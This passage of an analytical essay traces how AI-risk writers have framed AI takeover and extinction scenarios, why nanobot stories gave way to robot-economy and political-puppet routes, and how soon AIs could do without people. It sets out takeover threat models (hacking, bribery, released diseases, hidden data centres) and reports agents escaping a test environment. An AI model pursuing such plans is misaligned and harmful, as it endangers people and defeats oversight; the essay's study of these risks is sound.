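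In a footnote he used this to answer sceptics. He argued that the lack of a concrete scenario would be a reasonable objection to a warning about a meteor strike or a natural pandemic, but that it is weaker evidence against AI risk because people have a good reason not to describe one.

He was surely right about recipes, but most people who ask "how?" don't want a recipe. titotal went through the diamondoid bacteria in great detail without enabling anyone to build one, and Karnofsky could describe front companies and hidden servers without giving much help to a would-be tyrant. An advocate can usually name the kind of weapon, the resources the AI would need and the point at which people might stop it, but leave out the laboratory protocol. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a withheld scenario from one that doesn't exist.

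Nielsen's next paradox is that a strong enough warning may prevent what it predicts. He imagined someone in the late 1930s or early 1940s publishing a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. People would then have been much less likely to build them. Climate change is a milder, real example. Fear of it has helped renewable energy grow by about 15% a year, while fossil fuels have grown by a few per cent at most.

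It is hard to judge a warning afterwards, since a disaster that never comes could mean that the warning was wrong or that it worked. That difficulty is a poor reason to leave out the mechanism. Physicists on the wartime bomb project wondered whether they might ignite the atmosphere. They could check because the worry concerned a particular reaction, the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and their calculations showed that it wouldn't sustain itself.

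The remaining paradox is that, as Nielsen wrote, any route to extinction that people can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters cleverer than they are. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this problem "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen thought people could see a little way through it, since even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

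Being able to describe a plan shows that it doesn't need superhuman intelligence only if the description is complete enough to follow. A person can outline a flight to the Moon without being able to design the rocket, and an AI might likewise carry out a plan that people can describe but not execute. A plan that really doesn't need superhuman intelligence is more worrying because a less capable AI could try it, and Karnofsky based his whole case on this point.

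Nielsen conceded that all three obstacles would exist even if the fear of AI were "total baloney". The paradoxes explain why a true warning might be vague, but they would make a false one just as vague, so the vagueness is not evidence for the warning.

### "Literally anything goes"

Torres mocked the specific scenarios, but also argued in Truthdig that advocates who decline to name a mechanism are left with an argument that has no content.

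Torres criticized an inference from Arthur C. Clarke's law that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Torres imagined bringing a Neanderthal to the present, where smartphones and brain surgery would look like magic. Believers in AI doom could say that people today are in the same position. By this reasoning, people can't think of a plausible way for an AI to kill everyone, but a superintelligence would have technology beyond anything they can think of.

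Torres replied that once magic is allowed, there are no rules left, so the AI might magically destroy everyone or it might not. Believers would answer that they have arguments for expecting it to *try*, since many different goals would lead it to get rid of people. But humans devised those arguments using human concepts. If an AI's methods are as far beyond people as an owner's plans are beyond a dog, the AI's motives might be too. Torres concluded that there was nothing meaningful to say, and quoted Wittgenstein's advice to be silent about what we cannot speak about.

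Torres's Neanderthal and Yudkowsky's medieval craftsmen are nearly the same example, but the two writers draw opposite conclusions from them. I think Yudkowsky is right that people can predict some of a technology's effects without understanding how it works. A Neanderthal who had watched modern people for a week couldn't explain a rifle, but could predict who would get the deer. Similarly, almost nobody who plays Stockfish can understand its moves, but they still expect it to win.

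But the Neanderthal knows that the hunter wants a deer, and we know that Stockfish is built to reach checkmate. Torres's point about motives is much harder to answer, because nobody knows what goals a future superintelligence would have. The usual reply is that energy, materials and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so we can predict that it would seek them whatever its goals are. This is a substantive argument that people can examine and criticize, but it doesn't justify great confidence. When Phillips asked Yudkowsky how sure he was that everyone would die if people built a superintelligence under anything like the conditions of 2023, he said about 99%. Someone who stresses how little we can foresee should find it hard to be that sure of the outcome.

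Nielsen noticed that people become sceptical when somebody gives an AI godlike powers, so he left AI out of his thought experiment about unknown technology. He imagined asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could use to destroy the world. He called this a "recipe for ruin". Whether one exists is a question about physics and today's technology, and you have to ask whether an AI could find the recipe only after answering that question.

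Nielsen used Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice that is solid at room temperature freezes the oceans after a single crystal touches them. People sometimes object that such a crystal, if it could exist, would already have formed by chance. Nielsen answered that even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might never form by chance, yet a designer could still make it. His real example was from about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a way of using sunlight that gave off oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. He called it perhaps the first victory by a grey goo.

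This supplies the rules that Torres said were missing. But Nielsen had no proof that a recipe for ruin exists, and allowed that an AI might speed up science enormously without finding one. He said his view that people should be extremely concerned was an intuition. He later moved further from the rogue AI of the nanobot story. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone, and that many people wrongly dismiss the risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

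### How, exactly?

The complaint came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked how this could happen and gave two broad answers, that people could use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Coxon said he needed to work on explaining this. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him as finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

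Some of the complaints were about a different kind of vagueness. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post lacked proof and gave the public nothing to act on. She wanted emails, screenshots, projects that somebody could shut down and laws that somebody could pass, and a better story about nanobots or hacked drones would have provided none of these. She thought the post had spread so far partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a tangible example of an AI going rogue.

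People who work on AI risk have made the complaint too. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the dominant narrative avoids discussing how specifically AIs would kill us. The author largely agrees with a criticism that such arguments show catastrophe is conceivable but don't help anyone decide what to do. If you think an AI might use a virus, you can screen DNA orders, and if you think it might hack missiles, you can keep it away from them. If you have no idea what it would do, about all you can recommend is not building it. Yudkowsky supports that recommendation, but it offers little to anyone who expects people to build it anyway.

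Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, was more dismissive. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, he ranked five scenarios roughly from vaguest to most precise, and argued that they also ran from least to most probable. He put "We'll never know" first, as the least probable, and called it an annoying catch-22, like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

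The ranking is logically odd. "An AI kills everyone somehow" can't be less probable than "an AI kills everyone with a virus", because a virus is one of the ways it might happen. Walsh's stated reason for comfort was that superintelligence may still be some distance away, which is a claim about timing. But even when a vague claim is more probable than a precise one, it can be worse supported, because nobody can test it piece by piece. I suspect this is what really annoys people.

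### Counting the routes

Another reply to "how?" is that there are so many ways that it hardly matters which one the AI picks. The most systematic list is in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which covers events that kill all or almost all humans. It separates deaths that nobody intended from deaths that somebody did, then divides the intended ones by whether a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intended them. Critch and Tsimerman want people to discuss these futures openly, because it can feel fantastical to be the one who raises them, and people need to know that others find them plausible before they can cooperate on prevention. Nielsen, by contrast, wanted to preserve vagueness, though a list of categories is much less specific than a set of instructions.

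Every possible case falls into one of the five categories, but that is because of how Critch and Tsimerman drew them. It doesn't make any of the cases likely. To get a high probability from a large number of routes, they have to be fairly independent. Suppose there were ten, each with a 5% chance of working. If they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%

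Now suppose that the AI must first copy itself to computers that nobody can switch off, and has a 20% chance of succeeding. The total drops to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 20%. (All these figures are made up.) Most takeover stories share steps like this. The AI has to want power, hide what it is doing and survive until it no longer needs people. Listing more weapons won't persuade a critic who doubts one of those steps.

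Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined some of the routes separately. One of them explained in Scientific American that they considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that this would be very hard, though not completely impossible, and didn't think nuclear weapons could do it. ABC News also reported RAND's finding that strict safeguards currently prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this might change if countries included AI in launch decisions. In RAND's bioweapon scenario, humans were still in charge of the attack.

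Yudkowsky could reply that a list of human ideas would look like this, and that a more capable AI would find something better, as Stockfish would in chess. That may be true, but he is then relying on the chess analogy again, and the number of routes people can name adds very little to it. RAND also set an extremely demanding test. An AI that killed half of humanity and ruled the rest would have failed it, but would still have done everything Karnofsky and Carlsmith were worried about.

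## Did ridicule cause the change?

The mockery of 2023 can't explain most of the alternatives to the nanobot story, because Christiano, Carlsmith and Karnofsky had already written theirs. But people had been finding the nanobots hard to believe for at least a decade, including some who worried about AI themselves. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a mid-2022 essay on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón wrote that many people dismissed the whole danger because of "sci-fi" elements such as nanotechnology that appears overnight. Earlier disbelief could therefore have influenced the change in examples.

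| Date | Scenarios and statements | Mockery, disbelief and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | | Jokes about grey goo |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter, with nanotechnology as its leading example | |
| 2013 | | *For FAI*, a complaint on LessWrong about nanotechnology |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with nanobots and several routes that don't need them | |
| March 2019 | Christiano's *What failure looks like* | |
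| April 2021 | Draft of Carlsmith's report | |
| September 2021 | Yudkowsky's first known use of "diamondoid bacteria" | |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes, Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky | |
| Mid-2022 | | Ricón's essay on Nintil |
| February 2023 | Yudkowsky on Bankless | The "death cult" question in the follow-up session |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* | Laughter in the White House briefing room |
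| May 2023 | Personal essay by Carlsmith | |
| June 2023 | | Torres's article in Truthdig |
| July 2023 | Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours | |
| September 2023 | | Investigation by titotal |
| November 2023 | Yudkowsky explains why he mostly avoids "diamondoid" | |

Christiano had published his post and Carlsmith was circulating his draft by the time Yudkowsky came up with the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", so neither text could have been a response to mockery of it. Karnofsky's post came out in the same month as *AGI Ruin*, too soon for him to have seen the public reaction to *AGI Ruin*. Only his July 2023 interview came late enough to be a response to the mockery, but its main argument was already a year old.

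The dates also limit how much COVID-19 can explain. The pandemic taught people how a disease spreads, which may have made an engineered virus easier to picture than a nanobot, but Christiano published about nine months before the first known cases. Carlsmith and Karnofsky wrote during the pandemic, and it may have inspired the emergency in Carlsmith's example, where people are tempted to rely on clever chimpanzees. Neither of them made disease the main weapon, so COVID-19 probably explains an example or two at most.

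Language models are a more plausible cause, because anyone who has used one can imagine an AI that works like a remote employee. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after all three accounts. Earlier models may have had some influence, especially on Christiano, who worked with them at OpenAI.

### Disbelief before 2023

In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer expressed astonishment at smart people who believe preposterous things, and gave as examples Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, a geneticist who ran the US National Institutes of Health and believed that Jesus rose from the dead. The same journalist had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and that interview had not gone well.

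For a long time Yudkowsky mostly wrote for people who were easier to convince. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* says discussion of self-improving AI grew up in overlapping communities of futurists and transhumanists, who liked technology and had absorbed a lot of science fiction. Yudkowsky once wrote on LessWrong that the site might need an introduction to nanotechnology for people who hadn't read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* at twelve or *Nanosystems* at twenty. The reader he was answering agreed, and reported seeing several sceptics on social media who rejected AI risk largely because of his leaps of faith about nanotechnology.

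Nintil quotes a 2019 talk in which the researcher Ben Garfinkel said that many AI researchers, perhaps most, also tended to "bounce off" summaries of the arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel himself found the usual scenarios hard to connect to anything recognisably plausible, partly because they often relied on a massive jump in a single system's abilities.

By then, people who worried about AI needed to convince researchers, donors and officials, few of whom had grown up reading Drexler on nanotechnology. An author might have left out nanobots to suit these readers, without ever having been mocked for mentioning them.

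Saying that the three writers *changed* their example is also a little misleading, because their published accounts don't revise earlier nanobot stories of their own. Christiano trained language models, Karnofsky had evaluated charities and Carlsmith is a philosopher. They described the danger in ways that made sense to them. As more people like them wrote about AI risk, the movement could appear to be dropping an embarrassing story even if nobody in it had changed their mind.

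### Karnofsky: "serious and real"

Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that many people have trouble taking misaligned AI seriously, and that he would try to make the idea "feel more serious and real". The disbelief of sceptics therefore influenced how he wrote.

They doubted, though, that AI would go to war with humans at all. Karnofsky didn't name nanobots as the obstacle, and he doesn't seem to have been very afraid of ridicule. He compared the danger to the *Terminator* films, without the time travel or the human victory, and warned that what followed would "necessarily feel wacky" to some readers. If he had mainly wanted to sound respectable, he would have left that comparison out, since Ricón noticed that some AI risk researchers dislike comparisons with Skynet, the computer in those films.

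Karnofsky said he set superintelligence aside because he didn't think the danger relied on it. An argument with fewer assumptions is harder to refute, whether or not anybody mocks the longer one. He still summarised Bostrom's version for readers who might find it convincing, which he probably wouldn't have done if it embarrassed him. His own comparison was no less strange, since he asked readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. But readers can see why that would be worrying without knowing any chemistry. He could also put numbers on his argument because he had Cotra's estimates, which didn't exist when Bostrom was writing.

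Karnofsky may simply have doubted that nanotechnology would work. The organisations he co-founded had looked into it long before. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* is a brief overview of the technology's dangers, a format GiveWell used to decide what to research further. Open Philanthropy (2014) spoke to the scientist Adam Marblestone about whether molecular manufacturing was plausible and how well anyone could track progress towards it. So Karnofsky had access to expert opinion on nanotechnology eight years before he relegated it to a footnote. That opinion may have made him cautious, but he didn't give it as a reason in the post.

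A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suspects that, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy as a whole settled on opinions that would balance the contempt it got from the different people it cared about. Only opinions from before ChatGPT count as evidence, because ChatGPT changed which opinions drew contempt. The theory would also cover Carlsmith, who wrote his report for Open Philanthropy. It fits poorly with a post in which Karnofsky told the public that AIs might kill or enslave everyone, though the suspicion is a reasonable one to have about any organisation that depends on its reputation.

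There is strong evidence that public disbelief affected Karnofsky's presentation, but only weak evidence that he avoided nanobots because people found them ridiculous. Drafts of the post, or Shulman's comments on them, could settle the question if they showed Karnofsky moving nanotechnology into the footnote and explaining why.

### Christiano: a different forecast

Christiano admitted keeping the robot armies in the background of his 2019 story partly because he expected disbelief. This is direct evidence that he adjusted a scenario to suit his readers. But he toned down robots, which other writers have since offered as the believable alternative to nanobots.

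His views on how fast AI would advance better explain the absence of nanobots. Garfinkel was already recommending his writing in 2019 to people who wanted to know why massive jumps might be implausible. Anyone who expects weaker AIs to change the world first, as he did, will tell a different story from Yudkowsky's, even if everyone takes nanobots seriously.

Christiano had little reason to fear ridicule when he replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022, because many of Yudkowsky's readers took nanobots seriously. He still argued that weaker AIs would come first, and he even criticised people for preferring accidents that sounded less like science fiction. He would be unlikely to make that criticism if his main aim had been to distance himself from science fiction.

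The evidence that ridicule of nanobots influenced Christiano is therefore very weak, though he clearly held back mention of the robots to avoid disbelief. Private notes from before March 2019 could change this assessment if they showed that he started with nanobots and removed them for publication.

### Carlsmith: a failure of imagination

Carlsmith's case is more complicated because the nanobots had failed to move him. In his 2023 essay, he put this down partly to being bad at imagining them. But more ordinary machines didn't help much either. He remembered looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether to picture it covered with computers, and looking at a church and wondering whether to imagine robots tearing it apart. If the robots felt as unreal as the nanobots, replacing nanobots with robots would not have solved his problem.

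He may have absorbed some embarrassment about science fiction without noticing it. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and later asked himself what had been so hard about imagining "Siri, but smarter". He thought it was partly that he felt the real future couldn't resemble any science fiction, even the realistic kind, so he had pictured almost nothing. Ridicule could have this effect even on people who never hear it directly, because they learn to distrust any picture that reminds them of a film.

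Language models eventually made the danger feel more real to Carlsmith. By the spring of 2023 he had seen Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself, and ChaosGPT, which somebody had set up with the goal of destroying humanity. People who worried about AI had long predicted that agents would run loose on the internet and that some humans would help them, and now he could watch this happen in his browser. But he had already listed hacking, hired helpers and copied AIs in his 2021 report, so the new models can't explain why he included them, though they may explain why other people came to find such scenarios easier to believe.

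Carlsmith's report suggests a simpler reason than ridicule. He didn't want his argument to depend on a sudden leap by one AI, so he needed a list of things that almost any capable AI might do, which excluded inventing a new kind of microscopic life.

The evidence that ridicule influenced Carlsmith is weak. He had a possible motive for leaving nanobots out, since they felt unreal to him, but nothing connects that motive to his decision about what to put in the report. Versions earlier than the April 2021 draft, or early readers' comments on that draft, might show whether he considered including them.

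### Advice to leave the nanobots out

*For FAI* appeared six years before Christiano's post. In it, leplen, whose day job was to devise new arrangements of atoms, compared building with molecular nanotechnology to making Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. But the main complaint was about publicity. The nanobots made leplen nervous about sharing material on AI risk with colleagues. Had leplen come across them before learning to like the site, the whole movement would have looked like "soft science fiction". In leplen's view, an AI could take over by manipulating people, rigging elections and making friends, and the post recommended saying that instead.

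leplen also noticed something odd about how the example was supposed to work. An AI that invents nanobots is less probable than an AI that does anything dangerous at all, but people add the nanobots to make the danger sound *more* plausible. This can succeed, because a detailed story is often easier to believe than a vague one. It fails if the reader finds the detail harder to accept than everything else.

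Yudkowsky answered by recommending *Nanosystems* and saying that people had already had this discussion. leplen replied that the matter might be settled for Yudkowsky but wasn't for his audience. Another commenter defended the nanobots as a teaching tool, because people often say that an AI would never kill everyone since it would need humans to do things for it, and nanobots show them an obvious way it might not need humans. Yudkowsky was still using the example in *AGI Ruin* nine years later.

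Effective altruists use the phrase "weirdness points" for the more general problem that an audience will put up with only so many strange ideas from one person. On this view, advocates should limit themselves to the strange ideas that matter, and someone who already has to defend superintelligence might be wise to leave out nanobots. Another LessWrong writer advised that when people are asked how an AI would do something, they should answer with things humans can already do and avoid "magic"-seeming technology.

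Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, made a similar argument using probabilities in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He noted that many people think nanotechnology unlikely and superintelligence unlikely, and so find the combination more unlikely still. Suppose a reader gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent (the figures are made up). The chance of both is:

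0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

Turchin thought much of the scepticism about AI risk came from readers multiplying the chance of superintelligence by the chance of nanotechnology. This is a mistake if nanobots are only one example, because the 1% figure then covers only one route to catastrophe. The two chances also aren't independent, since a superintelligence would make nanotechnology more likely. But an advocate who begins with nanobots encourages readers to make this calculation.

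Turchin therefore wrote a scenario that needs neither nanobots nor an AI far beyond human intelligence. In the same post, he still called nanotechnology the best candidate for the machinery an AI would need to do without people. He is the clearest example of someone who changed the story for the audience without changing his own opinion.

Ricón had similar reasons, and he wrote before the mockery of 2023. He quoted *AGI Ruin*, treated GPT-3 as a current model, and said that an article Cotra published in the summer of 2022 had come out while he was writing. Besides the diamondoid bacteria, he quoted a 2016 suggestion that a superintelligence might find a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it. He found such stories hard to reason about because he kept thinking they might run into physical limits.

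He examined how much danger remained without them. He assumed that advanced nanotechnology was impossible, that an AI could not keep making itself dramatically smarter, and that it was no more persuasive than the best human con artist. It would still be fast, remember everything and plan better than people. He also gave it a goal hostile to life, so that the only question was whether it would win. He still found plenty of danger, and concluded that advocates should make this case first and introduce the more speculative technology afterwards.

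Ricón gave two reasons for this in Nintil. He wanted "to reach a broader audience", and he thought an argument should use only the premises it needs. His objection to science-fictional inventions was that nobody could yet tell how they would turn out, not that they were impossible. He repeated a complaint from the 2013 discussion, nine years earlier, quoting a line that called nanotechnology "needlessly science-fictional". He credited the line to leplen, but it was written by a commenter who agreed with leplen.

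Ricón praised Karnofsky's post as a good recent attempt at a concrete case, but his praise isn't evidence of why Karnofsky wrote it. Shulman had helped Karnofsky with the post and also commented on Ricón's essay, so the three evidently knew some of the same people and could easily have exchanged advice about science fiction.

Ricón and Turchin both said that other people's disbelief influenced them, which is strong evidence that it did. Neither needed anyone to make fun of nanobots first. They had noticed that sensible people found the example improbable, and Ricón also had his own doubts.

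### Yudkowsky changes a word

If ridicule had a large effect on anyone, it should have been Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and got most of the mockery. In September 2023, titotal thought Yudkowsky had stopped using the phrase while the investigation was under way, although others still used it. Yudkowsky more or less confirmed this in his November comment. He wrote that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" "causes people to panic" about the lack of a known way to build diamond structures atom by atom.

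By his own account, he changed his wording because people raised a technical objection. Mocking remarks may have helped, but he didn't mention them. Torres had called the diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" that June, and one commenter under titotal's article had "long loathed" the phrase after realising that Yudkowsky had made it up. The published article can't have caused the change if titotal was right that Yudkowsky had already stopped using the phrase.

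Yudkowsky had already used a phrase similar to the replacement in his TED talk earlier that year, and the new name came from his old explanation of why the machines would be strong. In his scenario, the machines were still microscopic, and they still copied themselves and killed everyone. He didn't concede that diamondoid wouldn't work, and the word "panic" suggests that he thought people were overreacting.

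In the argument about covalent bonds that followed, readers urged him to change the example as well as the name. One suggested that an AI could release ten engineered pandemics a month, which would require little more than existing biology. Another had told people about a pandemic in which the AI controls the only medicine and uses it to make a small workforce maintain its computers. People responded better to this scenario than to nanotechnology, and it sounded less like science fiction, though the reader had tried it on fewer than ten people.

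The medicine story gets around Yudkowsky's usual objection to pandemics, at least for a while, by keeping alive the people who run the computers. But he also feared that a pandemic would make people think of a Hollywood plot in which humans beat the disease and hunt down the AI in its hidden cave. He wanted them to understand that in real life they would just fall over dead. He conceded that it might be possible to make the argument with biology alone, but he was nervous about trying.

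So Yudkowsky also chose his example partly for its effect on people, and he thought nanobots would have the better effect. Ricón and Turchin worried that the audience would find the weapon implausible, while Yudkowsky was more concerned that people would believe in it and imagine themselves winning.

Yudkowsky has since made nanotechnology less prominent without abandoning it. One reader was pleased that *If Anyone Builds It*, his 2025 book with Soares, no longer treated exotic nanotechnology as the main threat. But in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that microscopic factories that copy themselves using sunlight may "strain credulity", then defend the idea with the example of algae.

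There is strong evidence that objections changed Yudkowsky's vocabulary, only weak evidence that ridicule did, and no sign that either changed his mind about what an AI could build. Somebody could learn more by counting how often he said "diamondoid" in his posts and interviews each month, and to whom. If he dropped the word in public but kept using it with people who knew Drexler's work, he was probably choosing his words to suit his audience. If he dropped it everywhere at once, he may have come to think it was the wrong word.

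## What does the argument gain and lose without nanobots?

Without nanobots, a takeover story no longer depends on an invention that may be impossible. But the AI needs more time and more human help, which gives people more chances to notice and stop it. It also becomes harder to explain how everyone on Earth would die.

### Killing people and keeping the power on

In Yudkowsky's story, nanobots killed everyone and replaced the human economy that keeps computers running. Critics mostly laughed at the killing, but replacing the economy is harder to do by ordinary means. A disease can't do that, as Yudkowsky had pointed out, so an AI that used one to kill everyone would probably destroy itself too.

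Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, made this requirement precise in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She described a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to maintain their own buildings and power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. She argued that they would need to become self-sufficient before killing the last human.

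In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin listed other advantages that nanobots would give the AI. If it built ordinary robots instead, people would see them and could attack before it had finished. If it couldn't kill everyone at once, the survivors would have time to fight back. It would still depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. Rival AIs would also have time to catch up with it.

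### Turchin's three stages

In Turchin's alternative, the AI takes over one country, builds robots there, and then attacks everyone else.

The AI might gain power by advising a politician who wins an election, or through a coup. Turchin thought it unlikely that any country would simply put an AI in charge of its nuclear weapons, because the people who look after them are very cautious. The AI would rule through human puppets to avoid alarming anyone. It would start with one country because a method that works on a dictatorship might fail in a democracy, and taking both at once would be hard.

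The AI would then build robots that could operate machinery designed for humans and make more robots. Turchin guessed that this might take about a year and that chip factories would be the hardest part. The country would be most vulnerable to attack during this period. The robot economy would eventually have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy and include hidden data centres that could survive retaliation. The AI would attack only after that, using a combination of known kinds of weapons.

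A year seems much too short for all this. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how quickly machines could make more machines if AIs did all the thinking. For every $5.4 of physical capital, American manufacturers produce about $2.6 of value a year. If all of that went into new capital, the stock would double in:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought thinks better management by AIs could cut the doubling time to about a year. Suppose the AI starts with 10,000 humanoid robots and needs 100 million. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at that pace. Forethought expects the pace to increase as robots become easier to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the AI would need a little under six years. It could save time by seizing existing factories, but the buildup would still be very large and visible.

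Forethought also reverses the usual order of the nanobot story. It expects people working under AI direction to come first, then robot factories, and nanotechnology only after those factories reach physical limits. If nanobots did arrive, the AI would already have an industrial base and wouldn't need them to stop depending on humans.

### Secrecy and speed

The table compares the nanobot story as told in *Full Transcript*, the Bankless interview, with the AI headquarters Karnofsky described on Cold Takes and Turchin's scenario.

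| | Yudkowsky's nanobots | Karnofsky's AI headquarters | Turchin's three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | Microscopic machines that copy themselves | AIs about as capable as people, in enormous numbers | Very capable AI, and robots that can build more robots |
| Time needed | A couple of days once the machines start multiplying; no figure for the design work | No figure, but long enough to build servers, factories and military equipment | Time to take over a country, then about a year to build robots |
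| Human help | One paid helper and a few commercial laboratories | Allies who own property, and perhaps a company or government | Political puppets and, at first, a country's workforce |
| Chance that people notice | Very low until everyone dies | Low at first, then high, though people may hesitate to attack | High while the robot economy grows |
| Result | Extinction | People dead, enslaved or contained | Most or all people dead |

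The nanobot scenario makes the boldest assumption about technology, which makes every later step easier. The other two scenarios start from assumptions that more people can accept, but the AI has to manage a long and complicated campaign.

The advantages of the nanobot scenario also depend on secrecy. An AI that developed nanobots with a whole nation's help, as Kokotajlo imagined, would be nearly as visible as the one in Turchin's scenario.

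### Two robots and a solar panel

A commenter under Turchin's post thought the AI might need much less than a robot economy. If a disease killed most people, a single robot with a roomful of equipment and some rooftop solar panels could scavenge parts from the ruins until it could build something better. Another reader objected that modern supply chains are so complex that the robot and its panels would wear out long before it could make new chips. The first commenter agreed that it would be safer for the AI to wait until it was self-sufficient.

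Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had a similar argument in the discussion of his "Foom and Doom" posts. His opponent granted that someone might build a misaligned superintelligence that needed very little computing power, but argued that it would need at least a year or so of real experiments to learn how to build nanotechnology. Until then, it would rely on human infrastructure, and people would have time to respond.

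Byrnes disagreed, even assuming that exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist. He thought a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money and break into almost every computer system within days or weeks. It could then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing what it wanted, including releasing new diseases and stopping anyone from building a rival. If the electricity grid failed, he thought it could rebuild as long as it had one robot and one chip connected to a solar panel.

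His opponent replied that taking over in this way would wreck the economy the AI depended on. The grid would collapse within days, and the robots would break down within weeks or months. Recovering could take the AI centuries.

Byrnes asked him to imagine that every human had dropped dead, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots it could control. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips can last for decades with maintenance. Every chip the robots salvaged could run another copy of the AI, and if one robot broke, the other could repair it. Human supply chains are complicated partly because companies want to make things cheaply. The AI could make chips by simpler methods that would be far too slow for a human business.

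The opponent hadn't realised that Byrnes's AI was off the grid. He conceded that it could rebuild "painfully and slowly", but still thought the hard part of a takeover was automating enough of the economy that humans stopped mattering.

Byrnes won the argument about whether such an AI could survive, given his assumption that a brilliant mind would fit on roughly one chip. An AI that needed a large data centre couldn't run on someone's roof. But in his scenario, the AI spends the days or weeks gaining money, computers and human helpers, and he accepted that running a full chip industry would take much longer. So his AI could seize power quickly without nanobots, but it would then be vulnerable for a long time, and any large group of surviving humans could be a serious threat during that period.

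### How soon could AIs do without people?

Cotra debated this with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). She thought a self-sufficient AI population was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years.

Lee had written about delivery robots that seemed to work well six years earlier but still weren't everywhere. He thought humanoid robots had clumsy hands and broke down too often. He also thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down.

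Cotra expected companies to train AIs on this kind of knowledge because making more chips would be very profitable. She also thought that robots' main weakness was their brains, which are improving fast. But she described a separate path in which superintelligent AIs direct laboratory research and develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Clara Collier, the moderator, called these "classic nanobots". Cotra didn't think anyone could safely assign this path a very low probability, so nanobots remain relevant even in a debate mostly about robots' hands.

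### Ruling people who are still alive

An AI that needs people would harm itself by killing them all, but it may still be able to rule them. Human dictators also depend on farmers and electricians. Byrnes pointed to Stalin, who took control of a country without superhuman intelligence. Byrnes's opponent agreed that a successful AI takeover would probably resemble Stalin's, but added that Stalin had spent years building alliances and had inherited a working state.

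In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes. Because people live in many places and can adapt, evidence that an AI could cause a terrible disaster isn't enough to show that it could cause extinction. That also requires an explanation of why nobody would survive.

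Michael Vermeer, who proposed RAND's study of extinction, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. His team thought an AI would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without them afterwards. Yudkowsky's nanobots would meet almost all of these requirements except the aim. An AI limited to existing means has to solve each problem separately.

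Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI which had permanently taken control could deal with the survivors whenever it liked. This is a good reply if the AI's control is permanent, and it makes the weapon matter much less than whether people could ever regain power. But once the AI has that control, the catastrophe has already happened in Carlsmith's sense, even if nobody else dies. Advocates who worry about losing control therefore give up very little when they drop the nanobots, while those who predict that everyone will die have to add a second stage in which the AI kills the survivors.

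### Whose intention?

Critch and Tsimerman sort these scenarios by who, if anyone, intended the killing, rather than by weapon, and they tell a story for each of their five categories.

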